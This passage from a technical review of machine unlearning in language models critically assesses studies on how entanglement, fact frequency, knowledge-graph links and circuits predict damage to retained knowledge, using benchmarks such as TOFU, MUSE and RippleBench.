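The same-wording group lost the most under every method, but all three groups lost a great deal, and the gaps between them are modest. Different starting values may explain part of the gaps. The same-wording group began at 0.77, the domain group at 0.73 and the entity group at 0.71. If gradient ascent had brought both the same-wording and entity groups down to 0.375, they would have lost 51% and 47%, respectively. The different starting values would then account for a little under half of the actual difference between their losses.

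Chang and Lee's results on TOFU are harder to interpret. They write that the same-wording group again lost more, but their listed scores show the opposite for three methods and a tie for NPO. Under gradient ascent, for instance, the listed scores fell by 42% for the domain group and 35% for the same-wording group. Chang and Lee may have swapped two columns. Each group had only 34 questions, so the experiment is weak evidence either way.

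Questions with the same wording usually also have the same kind of answer. Unlearning Rowling's birth date may make the model worse at giving birth dates in general, however the question is worded. Chang and Lee reworded the retained questions, and those from the same-wording group still lost more than the others (56% against 49% under gradient ascent). Since the new questions no longer closely match the forget set, shared wording at test time can't be the whole cause. But the two groups ended at almost the same level, 0.310 and 0.313, so the difference in losses comes almost entirely from their different starting levels.

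Another test used similarly worded questions about different subjects. The forget set was about people, so if closeness of subject predicted damage, questions about people should have lost the most. Under gradient ascent, they lost 51%, while questions about companies, creative works, products and fictional characters lost between 79% and 84%. (The scores for NPO on these four categories are identical to those for gradient ascent, so one set may be a copying error.) This counts against closeness of subject as a predictor, but shared wording doesn't explain the difference either, since all five categories have it. The model's knowledge of the other four categories was weaker before unlearning, so those answers may have been more fragile.

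Wording may also predict damage partly because similarly worded texts have similar embeddings and gradients, which other scores measure. *Rethinking Benign Relearning* attributes the return of forgotten content more to shared syntax than to shared topic, and reports that texts worded like that content align with it in both representations and gradients. CLaRE would miss some of this similarity because it ignores the words after the subject. *Standard vs. Modular Sampling* (2025) uses Chang and Lee's same-wording group and links the group's vulnerability to the question-and-answer form of the task. If that form is the cause, wording may be a much weaker predictor when the forget set consists of ordinary documents.

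The result can still help in choosing which retained questions to train on. When Chang and Lee added ordinary training on the same-wording group, that group's average score after unlearning was 0.41. It was about 0.30 when they trained on either of the other groups instead, and 0.26 when they trained on no retained questions. Training on the same-wording questions also protected the other two groups about as well as training on those groups' own questions. However, Chang and Lee used the same groups for training and testing, so some of the benefit may not carry over to new questions.

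### How often a fact appears in the training data

In *Not All Data Are Unlearned Equally*, Krishnan, Reddy and Mosbach (2025) tested whether facts a model has seen more often are harder to remove. They trained four small GPT-2 models, with 20 million to 210 million parameters, on 10,000 invented biographies. The biographies of one sixth of the people appeared ten times as often as the others, with the same facts in varied wording. The models also trained on questions about half of the people, none of them in the frequent group, and learned to answer questions about the rest. By the end of training, accuracy was similar for the frequent group and everyone else, at around 80%, so any difference after unlearning is unlikely to come from differences in accuracy beforehand.

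The researchers then trained the models to unlearn questions about either frequent or infrequent people, with a retain term. In the 20-million-parameter model, gradient ascent brought accuracy on the unlearned questions below 20% in both groups. But when given the beginning of a biography to continue, the model completed the unlearned fact about 20 percentage points more often for frequent people than for infrequent ones. The same pattern appeared in the larger models and with SimNPO. Training the models to say "I don't know" hardly affected biography completion in either group.

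They found a similar effect in OLMo-7B, a language model whose training data is public. They counted how often the two halves of a fact, such as a country and its capital, occurred within 200 tokens of each other in that data. The median count for the frequent facts was at least 100 times that for the infrequent facts. For the same drop in general performance, the model forgot frequent facts less than infrequent ones. In some runs it stopped producing the correct answer to a question about a frequent fact but still assigned a probability above 99% to that answer being true.

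Frequency therefore predicts how much a model forgets for a given amount of damage. If more unlearning training increases both forgetting and damage, removing a common fact as thoroughly as a rare one should damage more retained knowledge. However, Krishnan and colleagues varied the frequency of only the facts to be forgotten, so their experiment can't show whether rare *retained* facts are easier to damage. Knowing this would also help predict collateral damage.

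These results seem to contradict Zhao and colleagues' finding that most methods struggled with highly memorised images, which tend to be unusual ones, but the two studies judge unlearning by different standards. Zhao and colleagues wanted the unlearned model to match a retrained one, which can still classify an ordinary cat it has never seen. Krishnan and colleagues count any remaining ability to produce the fact as a failure.

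The damage outside the forget set also fits Chang and Lee's account. Unlearning used questions, and in the 20-million-parameter model, accuracy on questions about other people fell by 25%, while completion of their biographies fell by only 10%. OLMo also became worse at answering questions directly, but its scores did not fall on two multiple-choice tests that compare the probabilities of the options. A researcher who used only such tests would find no damage to predict.

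Frequency counts require the training data, which most developers of large models don't publish. *Anatomy of Unlearning*, by Borisiuk, Savchenko and colleagues, instead rates the popularity of each of the 28,600 Wikidata facts in its benchmark by the number of Wikipedia links and by a language model's judgement of how well known the fact is. The paper also reports that unlearning works differently on facts learned in pretraining than on facts learned in fine-tuning. All the facts in TOFU come from fine-tuning on invented authors, so a score that works there may not work on facts from pretraining.

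### Links in a knowledge graph

A popular fact usually has many connections to other facts. *What the "Spotless" Mind Remembers* measures these connections with a *co-mention graph*, which links two names if they appear together in a text. The graph for the Harry Potter novels has 1,296 characters, places, objects and events, with 35,922 links between those that share a chapter. A second graph, built from Wikipedia articles on US senators between 2000 and 2010, has 1,550 entities and 53,835 links.

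The score of a prompt x is

$$\mathrm{DWIS}(x,R) = \sum_{n\in N_x} \mathrm{freq}(n)\times 0.85^{\,\mathrm{hops}(n,R)} ,$$

where N_x is the set of entities that the prompt names, freq(n) is the number of times it names entity n, and hops(n, R) is the number of links from n to the nearest of a few central entities R, such as the main characters. A prompt that names only Hermione scores 1 if she is one of the central entities. If it also names Harry and Ron, along with a spell, a house and a battle that are each one link away from a central character, it scores 3 + 3 × 0.85 = 5.55.

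The penalty for distance is mild. An entity two links away still counts for 0.72, so the score depends heavily on how many names the prompt contains. The score correlates at 0.97 or more with three other measures from the study, including the total weight of the links between the named entities. Because it scores the prompt rather than the model, two models with very different internal structure get the same value.

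The researchers put 1,200 prompts in each domain to four language models, before and after unlearning. They unlearned either by overwriting with generic answers ("Who's Harry Potter") or by gradient ascent with a retain term. The correlation between the score and recall of the right facts was as follows:

| Model | Correlation with recall |
|---|---|
| Original | +0.39 to +0.51 |
| After overwriting | +0.16 to +0.33 |
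| After gradient ascent with a retain term | −0.14 to −0.25 |

The correlation changed sign in all eight combinations of model and domain. If gradient ascent had only made every fact harder to recall, the correlation would have moved towards zero but not past it. The researchers suggest that a well-connected fact shares parameters with many others in the forget set, so gradient ascent on each of those others damages it again. By contrast, overwriting changes the model's answers but may leave the connections in place. After gradient ascent, the model was also more likely to fabricate answers to high-scoring prompts.

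A simpler explanation, which needs no graph, is that gradient ascent pushes the model away from text about Harry Potter, and a prompt full of names from the novels resembles that text more than a prompt with one name does. Counting names might then predict recall just as well. In either case, the correlations are too weak to predict recall on individual prompts, since a correlation of −0.25 accounts for about 6% of the variance.

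To test for a causal effect, the researchers rewrote 100 low-scoring and 100 high-scoring prompts in each domain to change their scores. The share of factual answers changed as follows:

| Change to the prompts | After overwriting | After gradient ascent with a retain term |
|---|---|---|
| Low scores raised | 0.11 → 0.69 | 0.13 → 0.04 |
| High scores lowered | 0.74 → 0.12 | 0.37 → 0.62 |

The changes match the signs of the correlations, but the rewriting also changed how much information the prompts contained. One rewrite took a sentence in which Hermione casts a spell to protect her friends and named the spell, the friends, the place and the battle. Another replaced the names of four characters, the Room of Requirement and Lord Voldemort with "several students", "a hidden room" and "the final battle". A model can repeat or build on facts in the prompt, and it may not recognise the subject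 without the names. The model's stored knowledge is the same in both cases, so the experiment shows that the prompt affects recall but doesn't show that connections inside the model do.

The results before rewriting also contradict the main finding. After gradient ascent, the models gave factual answers to 37% of the high-scoring prompts and only 13% of the low-scoring ones, whereas a negative correlation implies a lower rate for the high-scoring prompts.

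The researchers also trained classifiers to predict whether a response would be factual. The best, a random forest, reached an AUC of 0.834 on held-out questions. AUC is the probability that the classifier ranks a random factual response above a random non-factual one, so 0.5 is chance. The classifier's inputs included the unlearning method, model size, domain and prompt style, as well as four graph measures. The data also included responses from the original models, which recall much more than the unlearned ones, so knowing whether a model had undergone unlearning would help the classifier. The researchers don't report the AUC without the graph measures, so it is unclear how much those measures improve the predictions.

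Each graph measure alone gave an AUC of about 0.51, perhaps partly because positive and negative relationships cancel when the methods are pooled. A simpler classifier had an AUC of 0.80 on held-out questions, but this fell to 0.69 when it was trained on Harry Potter and tested on senators, and to 0.65 when the two were swapped.

Since all of these facts come from the forget set, the study doesn't test the score on retained knowledge. A graph extending beyond the forgotten domain could measure how closely each retained fact connects to that domain.

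### Circuits

Cheng, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Mechanistic Perspective and Circuit-Guided Difficulty Metric for Unlearning*, look for signs of unlearning difficulty in the model's internal processing. They treat a language model as a network of components, mostly attention heads and the feed-forward blocks (MLPs) in each layer, connected by *edges* that carry the output of one component to a later one. An example's circuit is the set of edges that matter most to the model's answer.

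They estimate the importance of an edge from component u to component v by

$$(a_u' - a_u)\cdot\overline{\left(\frac{\partial m}{\partial a_v}\right)} .$$

Here a_u is u's output for the original input, a_u′ is its output for an altered input, and m is a measure of the model's answer, such as its probability. The bar marks an average over a series of inputs between the original and the altered one, so the right-hand factor is the average sensitivity of m to v's activation. An edge scores highly if its signal changes a lot and the answer depends strongly on that signal.

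The difficulty score compares each example's circuit with two reference circuits:

1. Run trial unlearning to find a group of forget examples whose loss is high afterwards (easy to unlearn) and a group whose loss stays low (hard to unlearn). Repeat with five random seeds and keep the examples that turn up every time.
2. Extract a circuit for each group from the original model, as a list of ones and zeros that marks which edges belong to it.
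3. Extract the circuit of the example in question, and compute its similarity to the easy circuit, s_E, and to the hard circuit, s_H.
4. Calculate

$$\mathrm{CUD} = \frac{1-s_E}{(1-s_E)+(1-s_H)} .$$

If s_E is 0.8 and s_H is 0.6, the score is 0.2/(0.2 + 0.4) = 0.33, which counts as fairly easy. Swapping the two similarities gives 0.67. The formula uses no retained examples, so the score can reflect entanglement with retained data only indirectly, through the trial runs, which include a retain term.

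Computing the score requires trial unlearning runs, so Cheng and colleagues' description of it as available before unlearning is true only of the final run. The trial runs take extra compute, and their results may depend on the unlearning method. Scores from trial runs with Gradient Difference and with UNDIAL had a correlation of 0.76, so they agree on many examples but not all. The published objective for step 1 also seems incomplete. It chooses hard examples by minimising the sum of their losses plus a penalty on their number, which is lowest when no examples are chosen, so the actual search must fix the size of the group in some other way.

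To test the score, they used it to choose easy and hard forget sets from TOFU and compared these with the benchmark's default set. Forgetting in the table is 100 minus the overlap between the model's answers and the correct ones, and it was 22.0 before unlearning. The last three columns show the fall in retained performance from its pre-unlearning value of 79.3, divided by the rise in forgetting.

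| Method | Forgetting: easy | Default | Hard | Retained loss per point of forgetting: easy | Default | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient Difference | 50.4 | 43.4 | 33.2 | 0.02 | 0.05 | 0.52 |
| NPO | 57.9 | 54.0 | 35.7 | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.47 |
| SimNPO | 67.3 | 65.5 | 47.9 | 0.50 | 0.54 | 0.93 |
| UNDIAL | 68.6 | 68.3 | 57.9 | 0.44 | 0.50 | 0.66 |

With every method, the hard set forgot less and lost more retained performance per point of forgetting. A good predictor of collateral damage would show this pattern, which is missing from Zhao and colleagues' experiment with the Entanglement Score. The ratios use an assumed starting value of 22.0 for all three sets, although the model may have known the hard set better. If the hard set had started at 10, its average loss per point of forgetting over the four methods would be about 0.45, still above the default set's 0.35.

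The differences were larger when Cheng and colleagues made models forget which films particular users had watched. Retained performance with GPT-2 was 69.2 for the default set, 53.3 for the hard set and 80.9 for the easy set. The results with Llama 3 were similar.

The main weakness of these tests is that the reference examples already come from unlearning runs. If the hard set included many of the examples that resisted unlearning in those runs, we would expect them to resist again. A fair test would leave those examples out and compare the circuit score with simpler scores, such as the original model's loss on each example. It would also show whether the circuits add information beyond the results of the earlier runs.

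Simple features of the text don't seem to explain the score, whose correlation with input length was −0.02. The name of one invented author, Ji Yeon, was among the most common word pairs for both the easy and the hard circuits, so the score may separate questions about the same person, which a measure of that person's popularity could not do. The choice of similarity measure mattered little. Across three measures, average forgetting was 10.6 to 14.1 points lower for the hard set than for the default set.

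Easy examples relied more on edges between early layers, and hard ones more on edges in later layers, including some that lead directly to the output. For example, the edge from MLP 2 to MLP 6 appeared in 47% of easy circuits and 23% of hard ones, while the edge from MLP 9 to the output appeared in 20% of easy circuits and 36% of hard ones. A small set of edges also recurred more often in easy circuits. Cheng and colleagues suggest that unlearning can remove easy examples by disrupting a few connections, whereas hard examples depend on many. However, easy and hard circuits overlap a great deal, and the researchers did not test whether blocking or altering these edges makes an example easier to remove.

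Under another score, Memory Removal Difficulty, an example is hard if small random changes to the parameters barely affect its probability. On TOFU, this score's correlation with the circuit score was −0.27, so examples that are hard by one score are slightly more likely to be easy by the other. Although Cheng and colleagues take this to mean that the two scores capture different kinds of difficulty, testing both against the same unlearning results would show which is the better predictor.

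The circuit score also takes much more compute than counting words or names. Finding the reference circuits took 14 minutes for a forget set of 2% of TOFU, an hour for 10% and 104 minutes for 20%. Cheng and colleagues consider this acceptable for a forget set but too much compute for a whole retain set. A developer could therefore use the score to find the facts that will be hard to remove, but not to search for the retained facts most at risk.

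## Experiments that change entanglement and measure the damage

A score can predict damage without measuring its cause. In Zhao and colleagues' experiment, the forget sets with higher Entanglement Scores (ES) were also more memorised, so memorisation could have made them harder to unlearn even if entanglement did no harm. They call the two properties distinct because each set contained images with memorisation scores across the whole range from 0 to 1, but distinct properties can still be correlated.

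Topics whose hidden states lie close together also tend to share vocabulary, question forms and kinds of answer. More datasets would not solve this problem, because a researcher can adjust only for differences that someone has measured. A stronger test keeps the data and the unlearning method fixed and changes how entangled the forget and retain sets are in the model. Rewriting the prompts, as in *What the "Spotless" Mind Remembers*, does not change the model.

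Wybitul and colleagues ran the stronger test in September 2026. They trained six 254-million-parameter language models on English Wikipedia. The forget set was the biology articles, about 3.7% of the text. The retain set covered culture, geography, history, society and sciences unrelated to biology. A third group, the *adjacent* topics, covered medicine and health, chemistry, and earth and environment.

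### Separating biology by masking gradients

To vary entanglement, they used Selective Gradient Masking, which Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Data Filtering*, developed for a different purpose. It extends the method of *Gradient Routing* (2024), which blocks selected gradients during training to control which part of a network learns from which data. In each of the model's 16 layers, one of the 32 attention heads and 64 of the 4,096 MLP units belong to biology. Training then treats three kinds of text differently:

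| Training text | Forward pass | Parameters that the text updates |
|---|---|---|
| Biology articles | Whole network | Biology parameters only |
| A random 10% of other articles | Biology parameters set to zero | All other parameters |
| The remaining 90% of other articles | Whole network | All parameters |

Biology articles therefore never change the other parameters, and some of the other articles train the network to work without its biology parameters. Shilov's team removed biology knowledge after training by setting the biology parameters to zero. Wybitul and colleagues left those parameters in place and used masking only to produce models with different degrees of entanglement. They masked gradients for the last 0, 20, 40, 60, 80 or 100% of training steps and trained normally before that.

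Wybitul and colleagues then checked the six models with ES, maximum mean discrepancy and the sliced Wasserstein distance. By all three measures, biology moved further from both the retained and the adjacent topics as masking increased, with the largest change between 40% and 60%. The retained and adjacent topics also moved apart, though three to four times less than biology and the retained topics did. They suspect this is because articles on medicine or chemistry contain unlabelled biology, which the network learns partly in its biology parameters.

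### Damage at equal forgetting

The experiment applied RMU, weighted gradient ascent and weight-divergence regularisation to every model. Weighted gradient ascent puts somewhat more weight on biology tokens that the model still predicts confidently. Weight-divergence regularisation trains on retained text while pushing the parameters away from their original values. None of the three methods used information about where the biology was.

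There were 480 unlearning runs across all settings and seeds. Each run stopped soon after the biology loss passed that of a model trained without the biology articles, since a further rise would reflect general degradation. The table compares the most separated models (60% masking or more) with the unmasked one at a rise of 0.4 in biology loss, where the typical probability of the correct next token has fallen by a third.

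| Method | Damage to retained topics | Damage to adjacent topics |
|---|---|---|
| Weighted gradient ascent | About 4 times lower | About 4 times lower |
| Weight-divergence regularisation | About 1.3 times lower, with overlapping errors | Same order of models, with overlapping errors |
| RMU | About 4 times lower, but the 20% model did about as well as the most separated ones | No clear order |

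The result is clearest for weighted gradient ascent, where the unmasked model lost the most retained performance at every level of forgetting and the six models split into the same two groups as in the distance measurements. The adjacent topics are a harder test because the unlearning runs neither trained on them nor protected them. The fourfold difference on these topics shows that the benefit extends beyond text that the retain term repaired during the run.

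RMU did very little damage to any model. Its retained losses were about a hundred times smaller than those of weight-divergence regularisation, so in this experiment the choice of method mattered far more than the degree of entanglement. Wybitul and colleagues think an order may exist but that the adjacent losses under RMU were too small to reveal it. The 20% model is a clearer exception because it is among the more entangled models by all three distances, which would have predicted more damage than RMU did.

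The effect may be weak under weight-divergence regularisation because the method's objective contains no forget data. No gradient from biology data changes the parameters that biology shares with other topics, so the model loses whatever training on the retained text doesn't preserve.

### Other differences between the six models

Wybitul and colleagues trained one model at each masking level. The five seeds repeat only the unlearning, so the error ranges don't include variation between training runs. If masking had no effect, the three most masked models would still show the least damage one time in twenty. The three unlearning methods aren't independent tests either, because they all start from the same six models.

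Entanglement changes most between 40% and 60% masking, so the experiment mainly compares three models with little separation to three with much more. It gives little information on whether damage falls steadily as entanglement falls, which a developer would need to know to predict a difference in damage from a difference in ES.

Masking may also leave the model with less biology to forget. Before any removal, a fully masked model in Shilov and colleagues' experiments had a biology loss that an ordinary model could reach with 85% less compute. Krishnan and colleagues found that forgetting rare facts does less damage than forgetting common ones, so weaker knowledge of biology might partly explain the smaller damage. Wybitul and colleagues measure each model's loss from its own starting value, but equal rises in loss don't necessarily mean that equal amounts of knowledge were removed.

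A rough calculation suggests that this bias is modest. Suppose that loss is proportional to compute to the power −0.1, and that the ordinary model has a biology loss of 3. If the masked model knows as much biology as an ordinary model trained with 15% of the compute, its loss would be about 3.63. Raising the loss by 0.4 is then equivalent to dividing the ordinary model's compute by 3.5, but the masked model's effective compute by only 2.8. The masked model has therefore forgotten slightly less, but the difference is probably too small to explain a fourfold difference in damage.

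A more serious difficulty is that masking changes where the model stores biology. In *LACUNA*, Boglioni and Rousset (2026) placed invented people's personal details in chosen parameters of language models with 1 billion and 7 billion parameters. When unlearning targeted the right parameters, even a simple gradient-based method erased the details thoroughly. Shilov and colleagues used masking to confine Spanish to a few parameters of a small bilingual model. Even with the masking switched off, Spanish text produced its largest gradients, relative to parameter size, in those parameters. In the Wikipedia models, gradient ascent on biology might likewise change mostly the biology parameters, even without being directed at them.

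That would still count as lower entanglement, because entanglement includes shared parameters as well as shared hidden states. But the separate parameters might then be what prevents the damage, and the distance between hidden states might only be a sign of that separation. Measuring gradient alignment between biology and retained text in all six models would help distinguish these explanations, but the published checks cover only hidden states.

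Wybitul and colleagues acknowledge that masking may change other properties of the model. A useful control would be to mask a different topic and then unlearn biology. If damage fell just as much, the benefit would come from masking in general and not from the separation of biology. Shilov and colleagues have already used masking to remove articles on the military and warfare, so both this control and a repeat of the whole experiment on a second topic look feasible.

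The models are also tiny by current standards and may have had little training. The listed batch size of 16 texts would give each model about 160 million tokens from a collection of 3.7 billion, but 16 may be the batch size per processor, since Shilov and colleagues used batches of 512 for the same number of steps. The damage measure is loss on Wikipedia text, not performance on any task.

### Pushing hidden states apart in a trained model

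Gradient masking requires training a model from scratch. Tang and Khanna instead separate the hidden states of an existing model, which let them work with models of up to 8 billion parameters. Their method, CLReg, adds a contrastive term to an ordinary unlearning objective:

$$-\frac{2\tau}{B_fB_r}\sum_{i,j}\log\sigma\!\left(\frac{s(f_i,f_i^{+})-s(f_i,r_j)}{\tau}\right).$$

Here f_i is the hidden state of a forget example, f_i⁺ is that of a paraphrase, r_j is that of a retained example, and s is the cosine similarity between two hidden states. B_f and B_r are the numbers of forget and retained examples, σ is the logistic function, and τ is a temperature. Minimising the term pulls each forget example towards its paraphrase and pushes it away from retained examples, most strongly from the nearest ones. If τ is 0.5 and a forget example's similarity to its paraphrase is 0.9, the push away from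 a retained example has a weight of 0.45 when their similarity is 0.8 and 0.20 when it is 0.2.

Tang and Khanna prove that one small step reduces a forget example's similarity to a single retained example if the other hidden states stay fixed. With many retained examples, the result needs an extra condition, which held in 94% of the updates they logged. The proof doesn't cover a whole training run, in which retained hidden states also change.

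They added CLReg to five unlearning methods and tested it on three benchmarks, including TOFU and MUSE, which consists of news articles and Harry Potter novels. CLReg improved a combined score for forgetting and retention in all 25 pairs of method and test setting. They tuned CLReg's settings after fixing those of the base methods, which gave CLReg an advantage, but 14 of 16 variants on TOFU still beat the base method. The table gives results for SimNPO without and with CLReg. The forgetting score is 1 when the model has moved as far from its original behaviour as a retrained model has.

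| Setting | ES after unlearning | Forgetting | Retained performance |
|---|---|---|---|
| MUSE news, Llama-2-7B | 92.2 → 11.1 | 0.45 → 0.88 | 0.48 → 0.42 |
| MUSE books, Llama-2-7B | 0.039 → 0.021 | 0.94 → 1.00 | 0.61 → 0.60 |
| TOFU, Llama-3.1-8B | 20.2 → 5.9 | 0.91 → 0.97 | 0.67 → 0.70 |

These scores come from the models after unlearning, so they are not predictive. They confirm that CLReg moved the hidden states apart, which is what it trains the model to do. On the news articles, where ES fell the most, the model forgot much more but also lost more retained knowledge. Tang and Khanna's own figures therefore don't support their claim that CLReg achieved this fall without harming retained performance. Without a comparison at equal forgetting, the news result can't show whether separation reduced collateral damage. The TOFU result is better evidence that it did, because both forgetting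 and retention improved.

The news benchmark divides its articles into forget and retain sets at random, so a model retrained without the forget articles would have no obvious reason to represent the two groups differently. Pushing the groups apart may therefore make the unlearned model less like the retrained one. A privacy measure that is 0 for a perfect match went from −90.6 to +88.7, so an attacker could still tell that the forget articles were unusual, but now because the model had forgotten them too thoroughly.

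### Separating first, then unlearning

When CLReg runs alongside an unlearning method, it may help by separating the hidden states or simply by adding another push towards forgetting. To tell these apart, Tang and Khanna split the process in two on Llama-3.2-3B and TOFU. They first trained for five passes through the data with CLReg and a retain term but no forget loss. They then removed CLReg and ran the unmodified unlearning method for ten passes. The combined scores were as follows:

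| Method | 10 passes | 15 passes | 5 passes of separation, then 10 of unlearning |
|---|---|---|---|
| SimNPO | 0.688 | 0.734 | 0.771 |
| NPO | 0.648 | 0.654 | 0.704 |

The middle column is the fair comparison because it matches the total amount of training. For SimNPO, extra training alone explains more than half of the improvement over a standard run. Separation adds 0.037 for SimNPO and 0.050 for NPO. Three repeats of standard SimNPO differed by only 0.004, so these gains are probably not noise.

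However, the first stage itself cut extraction strength, a measure of how readily the model completes the memorised answers, from 0.890 to 0.434. Overall performance on other questions also fell, from 0.666 to 0.637. The second stage therefore started with about half of this memorisation already gone. Separation may have made the later forgetting easier or done part of the forgetting itself. A better control would reach the same extraction strength without separating the hidden states, then run the same second stage. The combined score also doesn't show how much of the gain came from retained performance.

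### Relearning, garbled answers and repeated requests

Tang and Khanna also tested whether separated knowledge is harder to recover. They trained each unlearned model on 40 of the 400 forgotten examples for 64 steps and tracked the probability of the right answers on the full forget set. They measured recovery as the average of this probability over training, scaled so that 0 means no recovery and 1 means a full return to the original model.

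For SimNPO, average recovery over three seeds fell from 0.33 to 0.23 with CLReg, and it fell in every seed. For Gradient Difference, it fell from 0.38 to 0.13. For NPO, recovery was already low without CLReg (0.07) and was about the same with it (0.08). This measure is most sensitive to early recovery, since four of the seven intervals it averages cover only the first eight steps. But the curves with and without CLReg converged within 64 steps, so separation slowed relearning but didn't prevent it.

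Raising CLReg's strength above 0.3 did not give more protection. With SimNPO, recovery was 0.31 without CLReg, 0.21 at a strength of 0.3, 0.24 at the default strength of 1, and 0.25 at 2, with one seed for each. At the default strength, the model also tended to answer questions about the forgotten authors with repetitive, garbled text, which improves the forgetting score because it doesn't reproduce the right answer. At a strength of 0.3, the answers were as coherent as those of plain SimNPO and about 80% of the gain in the combined score remained, so garbling can't explain most of the improvement.

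In another test, the model received four unlearning requests in a row on the news articles. Retained performance fell by 37% over the sequence with plain SimNPO and by 3% with CLReg. But plain SimNPO had also caused more forgetting by the end, with a score of 1.00 against 0.60. After the second request, when forgetting was similar (0.81 and 0.77), retained performance was almost identical (0.406 and 0.405). The final gap in retained performance may therefore be due as much to unequal forgetting as to separation.

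### The causal claim

The two designs are more convincing together because they have different weaknesses. Wybitul and colleagues compare damage at equal forgetting, so extra forgetting can't explain their result, but their training method stores biology in dedicated parameters. Tang and Khanna set no parameters aside and use much larger models, but their separation stage itself causes forgetting. Entanglement in the broad sense is therefore probably one cause of collateral damage, at least under gradient-based methods. The evidence that distance between hidden states is the aspect of entanglement responsible is weaker, since both interventions also changed other things.

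Both experiments also change the model and keep the forget set fixed, whereas a developer usually has one model and several possible forget sets. Those sets may differ in size, wording and memorisation as well as in entanglement. These other differences can outweigh a real effect of entanglement, as memorisation may have done in Zhao and colleagues' second experiment.

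## Where the damage falls under different unlearning methods

A score computed before unlearning is the same for every method, so it can predict the damage from several methods only if they all damage roughly the same retained knowledge. RippleBench measures the damage from eight methods on one set of questions, which makes it possible to check this.

### How RippleBench measures distance

Rinberg and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 4 name the main topic of each of the 1,273 biology questions in WMDP, which gave 584 different seed topics. For each seed topic, they retrieved the 1,000 Wikipedia articles with the most similar embeddings. Claude then extracted five to ten facts from each article and wrote five multiple-choice questions about them, for a total of 352,961 questions. The average loss of accuracy at each distance from the seed topics forms a *ripple curve*.

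The embeddings come from a separate text-embedding model, so the distance depends only on the articles and is the same for every model that undergoes unlearning. The main results use cosine similarity, and an alternative version uses an article's rank in the search results. For "Influenza B virus", the ten nearest articles include other flu viruses, ranks 50 to 100 include rhinoviruses and enteroviruses, and "Lists of films" is beyond rank 500. The search can also mistakenly match two meanings of a name. For example, the nearest article to "Agent Orange" is about an album.

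Crowd workers agreed with the ranking about which article was nearer 85% to 97% of the time when one was in the top ten and the other was far down the list. They did no better than chance when both were far away, so small differences in rank mean little among distant articles.

Each question appears at almost eight distances on average, because an article can be close to one seed topic and far from another. "Herd immunity" ranks between 250 and 500 for "Influenza B virus", but it is probably much closer to a seed topic about vaccines. Unlearning targets all the seed topics at once, so any harm to "Herd immunity" also counts as harm at the longer distance. This probably makes the curves flatter than if each question counted only at its smallest distance. Rinberg and colleagues considered that option but preferred the simpler average.

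### Eight methods on one model

The eight unlearned versions of Llama-3-8B-Instruct came from an earlier public release. Their curves have the following shapes:

| Method | How it works | Ripple curve |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient Difference | Raises the forget loss and lowers the retained loss | More than 25% below the original model near the target, with large losses at every distance |
| Tamper Attack Resistance (TAR) | Trains the model to resist later attempts to restore the knowledge | The same |
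| ELM | Imitates a model that doesn't know the topic | Smooth recovery with distance |
| RMU | Steers hidden states on forget data towards a random direction | Drop near the target, then recovery |
| RMU with latent adversarial training | Adds attacks on the hidden states during RMU | Moderate drop near the target |
| Representation Noising | Makes hidden states on harmful text resemble random noise | Drop near the target, then recovery |
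| Representation Rerouting | Makes hidden states on the topic perpendicular to the original ones | Moderate drop, with almost no loss far away |
| PullBack & proJect | Removes directions linked to the topic from the hidden states | Moderate drop, with almost no loss far away |

Every method did the most damage near the target, but the methods differed in how much damage they did and how far it extended. Some of that difference probably comes from unequal forgetting, since the methods that lowered accuracy most at distance 1 also tended to lower it most at distances 50 and 500.

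The amount of damage also changed during each run, and not always in the same direction. Accuracy fell steadily under RMU over eight checkpoints. It fell early under ELM and sharply under Gradient Difference, then partly recovered under both. A score computed from the original model has the same value for all eight checkpoints, so it can't reflect these changes.

It is less clear how well distance predicts damage within the target's neighbourhood. In an earlier version with 49,247 questions, Rinberg and colleagues concluded that damage was more closely related to whether a topic came from WMDP than to any continuous distance. The revised version emphasises gradual recovery instead. Neither version gives a correlation between distance and damage for individual topics, which a developer would need to judge the score.

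### Why close neighbours seem to survive

Rinberg and colleagues found that most methods lowered accuracy much less on RippleBench questions than on WMDP, even when the RippleBench questions were about the seed topics or neighbouring ones. They suggest that unlearning suppresses particular phrasings and leaves the underlying concepts largely intact.

This explanation may be wrong. The forget set in the WMDP paper's experiments was research papers, not the test questions. If the eight models trained on similar papers, they never saw the phrasings of the WMDP questions during unlearning. A difference in content seems at least as likely an explanation. WMDP tests specialist knowledge of the kind found in papers, while RippleBench tests facts from an encyclopedia, and unlearning could remove much of the specialist knowledge but leave the encyclopedia facts.

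RippleBench questions may also be easier to guess. On a subset chosen to be easy, crowd workers without access to the facts answered 47.6% correctly and chose "I don't know" 26.8% of the time. They were therefore right on about 65% of the questions they attempted. A model that has lost its specialist knowledge could still do fairly well on such questions.

Another problem is that the correct answer is C for 44.1% of the questions and D for only 8.1%. A model that has forgotten everything and always answers C would score 44.1%, compared with the 25% expected from random guessing. Rinberg and colleagues argue that this bias doesn't affect the change in accuracy, because the original and unlearned models answer the same questions. That holds only if unlearning doesn't change which letter the model picks most often when guessing. If the original model scores 70% and unlearning removes all its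 knowledge, its score would fall by 26 points if it then always answered C, but by 62 points if it always answered D. Shuffling the answers would remove the problem.

Even so, the gap matters when testing a predictor, because a test may find little damage even close to the target if the retained questions are general and the forgotten material is specialised. *Stress Testing Unlearning Algorithms* (2026) extends WMDP with expert-level but safe questions near the forget set, which would make a harder test.

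### Similar curves in different models

Rinberg and colleagues repeated part of the experiment on Mistral-7B, Zephyr-7B and Yi-34B. They report nearly identical curves across models and conclude that the ripple effect comes from the unlearning method rather than the base model.

That conclusion is broader than the evidence. Only ELM was tested on all four models. RMU was tested on Llama and Zephyr, and the other six methods were tested only on Llama. Zephyr is a fine-tuned version of Mistral, so the ELM comparison covers three separately pretrained models.

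The result still seems to conflict with the controlled experiment by Wybitul and colleagues, in which separating biology from other topics inside the model reduced damage about fourfold under two unlearning methods. Both findings can hold if ordinary base models are about equally entangled. Llama, Mistral and Yi were all trained on large collections of general text, with no attempt to keep biology separate. Wybitul and colleagues deliberately created much larger differences in entanglement, and when they separated biology only slightly, the differences in damage were also hard to detect.

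A ripple curve can also hide differences between models, because it averages thousands of questions at each distance. Suppose unlearning lowers one model's accuracy on virology by 20 points and doesn't change its accuracy on immunology, while the reverse happens in another model. If the two subjects are equally far from the target, both curves show the same ten-point loss at that distance. Text distance can't reveal that the first model stores virology closer to the target and the second stores immunology closer. A direct test would measure gradient alignment or hidden-state similarity in each base model and check whether it explains which questions each model can no longer answer after unlearning.

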